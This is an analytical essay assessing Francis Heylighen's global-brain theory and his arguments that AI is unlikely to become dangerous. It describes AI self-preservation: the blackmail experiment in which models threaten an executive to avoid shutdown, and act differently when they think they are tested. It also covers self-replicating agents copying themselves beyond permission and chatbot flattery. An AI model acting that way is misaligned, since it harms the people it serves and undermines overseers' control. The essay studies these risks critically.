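This is good evidence that the agents lacked research judgement, but it covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that beat the experts in *TasteVal*. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents full access to the web, so isolation does not explain the failures. The agents had plenty of information but used it badly, which is a different problem from the one Heylighen described in 2012.

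Newer results suggest that AI models are still weak at choosing questions and approaches. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This comparison is close to Heylighen's, since it sets an AI against a whole community. However, it scores models on how well they anticipated what people did, so a better idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

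In political science, Hall and Myers found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Together, these studies support Heylighen's view that AI research still benefits from human judgement, though they don't show that it always will.

### Would the network stay ahead?

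Another of Heylighen's arguments holds even if self-improvement never levels off. If a lone AI finds a way to become more intelligent, people and other programs can use it too. The network also has billions of people, their instruments and all its other software, so he expects it to stay ahead of any single part.

This assumes that discoveries spread, but a developer with an advantage has good reason to keep it, and a discovery can't help the rest of the network keep up if the network never receives it. For example, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even people with access to a better AI may not benefit fully from it, as the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest.

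In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Chalmers saw little reason to think that economic and cultural development could, within centuries, raise a community's intelligence by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. This also challenges Heylighen, who expects his version of the singularity around 2040, but Chalmers did not discuss the mechanisms Heylighen proposes for the network.

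Chalmers and Heylighen are closer in their views than this exchange suggests. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1998 that tools can form part of a person's mind. In 2010 Chalmers counted people with technologically extended minds as artificial systems, which would be AI+ if they became intelligent enough. He thought this route would be at best a first stage, because biological brains are slow.

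Chalmers classed seven of the 26 commentaries on his article as wholehearted scepticism, including Heylighen's. That is accurate for the kind of singularity Chalmers had in mind, but Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence sooner than Chalmers did. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades.

### Are today's AI systems in a vat?

When IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Heylighen pointed out that its knowledge came from millions of people. His 2026 paper makes much the same point about language models. The point is true of both, but it does not show that they can't go beyond what they learned from people, since every scientist also learns from others before discovering anything new. And if Heylighen counts every AI that has learned from people as part of the global brain, no success by such an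 AI could count against his theory.

Research agents are even less isolated, because they can look things up and run experiments. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, gives agents Internet access, which it calls "essential" for research. This supports Heylighen's claim that intelligence needs outside information, and also shows how easily developers can supply some of it.

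Few of these agents have bodies. In 2012 Heylighen saw robot hardware as a bottleneck, because a program cannot give itself better hands by rewriting its code. He now accepts that a robotic body should make an AI's experience of the world more realistic, since the AI could act on its own proposals and sense its surroundings directly.

Heylighen notes that language models do not learn from the prompts they receive, because their weights, the numbers that encode what they have learned, stay fixed after training. This limits a single model more than a series of models, since developers can train each new model on the results of its predecessors' work.

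If being in a vat means having no body, most language models are in one, and they have become far more capable than Heylighen's 2012 argument would suggest. If it means having no contact with people or the world, the argument does not apply to them, because they have always had such contact. In his 2026 paper, Heylighen makes the more modest claim that no independent AI can gather all the data it needs. But an AI could depend on people for data and still become much more capable than they are, just as a company depends on its customers without being limited to what they know.

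## Does he think superintelligence could be dangerous?

Heylighen expects superintelligence to benefit humanity, though he sees dangers on the way to it. With the global brain, he worries about breakdowns and about people losing touch with reality. With AI systems, he worries about misuse, flattery and unethical shortcuts, but he rejects the fear that they will try to take over, except for agents that can copy themselves and evolve. He is right that today's language models are unlike the single-minded machines of the best-known disaster scenarios, but he does not show that only such a machine could be dangerous.

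### A return to Eden

In *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) predicted that the global brain would probably acquire practical versions of four "divine" attributes within the next few decades. The table gives his definitions and the sources HuffPost (2014) lists for each attribute in a summary of the paper.

| Attribute | Practical definition | Expected sources |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | knowing everything needed to solve people's problems | AI, the semantic web, online courses |
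| Omnipresence | being available anywhere at any time | wearable computers, connected devices, cloud computing |
| Omnipotence | providing any product or service at negligible cost | robots, 3D printing, connected devices |
| Omnibenevolence | aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | education, abundance, closer contact between people |

Three of these are abilities, while omnibenevolence is an aim, and the global brain's safety depends mostly on it. It also has the weakest support. The HuffPost summary calls it "the hardest to justify with mechanisms" and defends it with the observation that people become less violent as they grow richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. Even if that is true of people, a network that nobody controls might not aim at their happiness.

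Heylighen lists four main dangers on the way to a global brain. Failures can cascade through a tightly connected world. "Psychological parasites" can spread and make people lose touch with reality. People can lose abilities through a passive, unnatural way of life. Changes that come too fast can provoke a conservative backlash. He thinks nobody can predict exactly how much harm these dangers would do, but that precautions such as a "global immune system" may prevent the worst.

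His optimism is older than this paper. Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, drew on two "Global Progress" papers from 2000, in which he and Jan Bernheim found that life expectancy, wealth, education, democracy, safety and even average IQ had risen worldwide for at least a century. People were also happier in countries that offered more health, wealth, safety, knowledge, freedom and equality, and he expected the global brain to increase all six. But a century of improving averages is weak evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe. Heylighen conceded in the same essay that society had become less stable and less controllable, which raises that chance.

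### Who would control the global brain?

In 2002 Heylighen answered the fear of losing control by saying that all the people in the global brain control it together, and that the network would cease to exist if they stopped using it. He also expected people's preference profiles to stay on their own computers, because the network needs only data on how often people in general make each choice.

Both answers look weaker now. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) points out that someone whose office edits its documents in Google Docs cannot really opt out. Everyone could leave together, but a captive public lacks the coordination to do that. She also describes companies collecting users' data and exploiting their psychology to keep them online. Heylighen himself saw part of this problem. He told Goertzel in an interview for H+ Magazine that commercial secrecy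 was a "major obstacle" to a true global brain, because it makes self-serving manipulation hard to detect.

Another fear is that one power will dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI without rivals. Heylighen's global brain seems to be the opposite. He told H+ Magazine that a human brain can give its full attention to only one hard problem at a time, but billions of people and computers can work on many at once. Goertzel replied that the bottleneck might return for problems too hard for any individual, and Heylighen agreed that this needed study.

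A network without a centre could still be a singleton. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom counts a strong set of global norms as one if it includes effective means of enforcement. Heylighen predicted a global consensus on values, and a global brain able to enforce it would fit Bostrom's description. If the consensus were wrong, nobody outside could correct it. Heylighen's best answer is that the network gets its intelligence from people who think differently, and would be no smarter than one person if they all made the same choices. This need for diversity protects people only if the consensus leaves them room to disagree.

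In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), from the same book as *Return to Eden?*, a commentator on one of the chapters found a benevolent global brain plausible, but saw no strong argument that it was more likely than a disaster in which individual AI systems become superintelligent first.

Schneider's main objection is that the global brain could itself become the uncontrolled AI. Companies test and correct their own products, but they increasingly connect these products to search engines, apps and one another. The connected services could form "megasystems" whose behaviour nobody designed and no company has the authority to change. She argues that checking each product separately is like studying one bird to explain how a flock moves. It may even be impossible to tell where such a system begins and ends, because one app can belong to several networks.

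Her evidence is thin so far. She cites an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek in which teams of AI players learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. This shows that interacting systems can find strategies nobody expected, but a game is very different from rival companies' services merging. She is also too harsh in saying that the older global brain theorists failed to foresee such problems, since Heylighen had warned of cascading failures and psychological parasites. Still, her objection is hard for him to dismiss. His theory holds that a network can have abilities and aims its members lack, so he cannot infer from the safety of each AI system that a network of them is safe.

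### Do AI systems have drives?

In his 2026 paper on values, Heylighen discusses AI systems themselves, starting with the difference between living and non-living things. A thirsty animal looks for water, but a river that dries up does not act to refill itself. An organism dies if its autopoiesis, or self-production, stops, so natural selection has given it a drive to seek the energy and materials it needs.

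This drive works through what Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill the organism. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its species can adapt to avoid the poison without that animal dying. Selectors that anticipate harm evolved later, so a person can avoid a thorny bush without first feeling the pain. Heylighen traces selfishness and the desire for dominance to organisms' competition for resources.

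He argues that AI has no such history. If a data centre lost power, the AI running there would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. He calls language models allotelic, meaning their goals come from outside, in this case from users. Developers and customers select models for usefulness, which makes the models submissive. On the same grounds, he denies that chatbots can suffer, as he had in March 2026 in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. He thinks the real danger is flattery, because chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions and even suicide.

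Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich support much of this in *The selfish machine?* (2025), which Heylighen cites. They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armed forces would favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones, so selection under human control need not produce selfishness.

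The comparison is a good reply to the claim that selfish AI is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about what training produces by accident, because breeders can select only for what they can see. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, as a form of vicarious selection. Evolution produced hunger and fear by selecting for reproduction, so training that selects for success at tasks could also produce lasting tendencies that nobody intended. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing long tasks might learn to avoid interruption, even without an evolutionary struggle for survival.

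Supplying the goals from outside does not remove the problem either. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though it does not value its own existence and the goal is entirely its owner's.

Heylighen's theory of drives also implies that the global brain is more likely than any chatbot to have a drive to preserve itself, because he describes global society as autopoietic. He could reply that global society has never competed with other global societies and cannot maintain itself without people. But depending on people would not necessarily stop it from sacrificing some of them, just as a body depends on its cells but sacrifices individual ones all the time.

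### Can intelligence be separated from values?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His famous example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into them, including its people. Heylighen replies that language models do not keep knowledge and values apart:

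1. A model learns to predict text that people have written.
2. People mostly write things that their readers find morally acceptable.
3. The model therefore learns which continuations are acceptable as well as which are true.
4. When it answers a prompt, it chooses among plausible continuations, and unethical ones are improbable.

For example, the model will almost certainly complete the prompt "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong". If someone asks for a system that maximizes paperclip production, the model will draw on information about machinery and materials. Heylighen says there is zero probability that it will propose human flesh as a raw material.

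This is a plausible explanation of why language models usually give decent answers without a list of moral rules. But it does not refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which agents are possible. The existence of one kind of AI that learns values and knowledge together does not rule out another kind that combines great ability with a terrible goal.

Even for language models, the link is looser than Heylighen suggests. He accepts that they need guardrails because a user may ask for help with a bomb or a blackmail note, and that users sometimes get around these guardrails. If a model needs training to refuse such requests, its knowledge alone does not reliably make it refuse. The second step is also doubtful. People write thrillers, war histories and accounts of real crimes, and in the middle of a thriller the plausible next event may be a murder. Human texts also contain ambition and the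 fear of death, so a model that absorbs human values may absorb those too.

### Would a pure maximizer be paralysed?

Heylighen makes a more general objection to instrumental convergence, the claim that most intelligent agents will pursue power, resources and survival because these help with almost any goal. He argues that any AI that judged every action only by its effect on a single overriding goal would run into the frame problem, because it could never examine all the consequences that might matter.

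He illustrates this with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which he says is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. The search is even harder in the real world, where a paperclip maker trying to remove every obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust and software bugs. The solutions would also interfere with one another, as when replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but adds a risk of rust. No increase in computing power could complete such a search.

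Organisms avoid it by using their values to judge what is relevant. Heylighen says language models do the same with values learned from people, and concludes that a superintelligence determined to remove every obstacle is "astronomically" implausible.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. It searched a limited number of moves ahead and estimated how good each position was. Those estimates gave the program a measure of relevance, as Heylighen requires, but they had nothing to do with human welfare. The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some values to guide its attention, but not that those values must be humane.

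An agent could seek power in the same way, by rules of thumb. People save money without listing everything they might one day buy, largely because they can't predict what they will need. Uncertainty therefore gives an agent a reason to acquire resources that are useful in many situations. The Roman emperors and modern dictators whom Heylighen cites as examples of the struggle for power never solved the frame problem either. An AI could be dangerous without removing every obstacle.

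He also gives practical reasons against building a pure maximizer. It would be less flexible and less creative, and it would exploit loopholes in the measure of success, like a teacher who drills pupils for the test. These are good reasons for developers to avoid such a design, but the last is also a warning about what might happen if they build one anyway.

His more promising argument is that many competing values limit one another. A person who wants to win usually also wants to be fair, and a model trained on many viewpoints may likewise avoid extremes. This should make current systems safer than the paperclip maximizer. However, people also have many conflicting values, and he observes that their history is full of wars and coups.

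### The blackmail experiment

An experiment at Anthropic tested how models behave when someone is about to replace them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's e-mail. In the main scenario, the model had a harmless business goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. It read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

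Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Many models also used blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict over goals. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious way out, so the percentages do not show how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The models are also more than a year old. But the results are a serious problem for the claim that unethical continuations are too improbable to occur.

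Heylighen's theory can explain the behaviour without assuming a survival instinct. The models had been trained on countless stories in which a threatened character uses a secret as leverage, and an affair, a deadline and access to e-mail all suggest that plot. They may also have copied the human wish to survive, which he would call an acquired preference rather than an inherent value. But one result fits the story explanation poorly. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. A model that was playing a part should have had less reason to hold back in a test.

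The executive receives the same blackmail e-mail whichever explanation is correct. If models can copy self-preservation from human texts, their lack of an evolved drive is much less reassuring than Heylighen suggests.

His own paper describes a similar case, in which an AI tries to save its user's job by blackmailing the user's boss. He thinks guardrails can prevent such obvious wrongs, and he expects them to become more reliable as training improves, citing Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). He may well be right, but safety then depends on the quality of the training, whereas his argument about drives was meant to show there was little to fear in the first place.

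### Agents that copy themselves

Heylighen does think AI could be dangerous if agents could copy themselves with variations. Those that spread best would become more common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They could evolve values of their own and compete with people for resources such as electricity. He compares them to computer viruses, but expects them to be far more dangerous because they would be intelligent and able to adapt. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to replicate. Boudry and Friederich make the same exception for AI that goes "feral" and reproduces without human supervision.

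This warning is sensible and follows from his theory, but it assumes that people decide whether agents can replicate. An AI model is a set of files, so an agent with access to its own files and enough computers could copy itself even if nobody meant to allow it. It would not need an evolved drive to make the first copy, because a criminal could instruct it to, or it could do so as a step towards finishing a task. Selection could then begin among the copies, so an allotelic system, which Heylighen considers safe, could produce systems of the kind he warns about.
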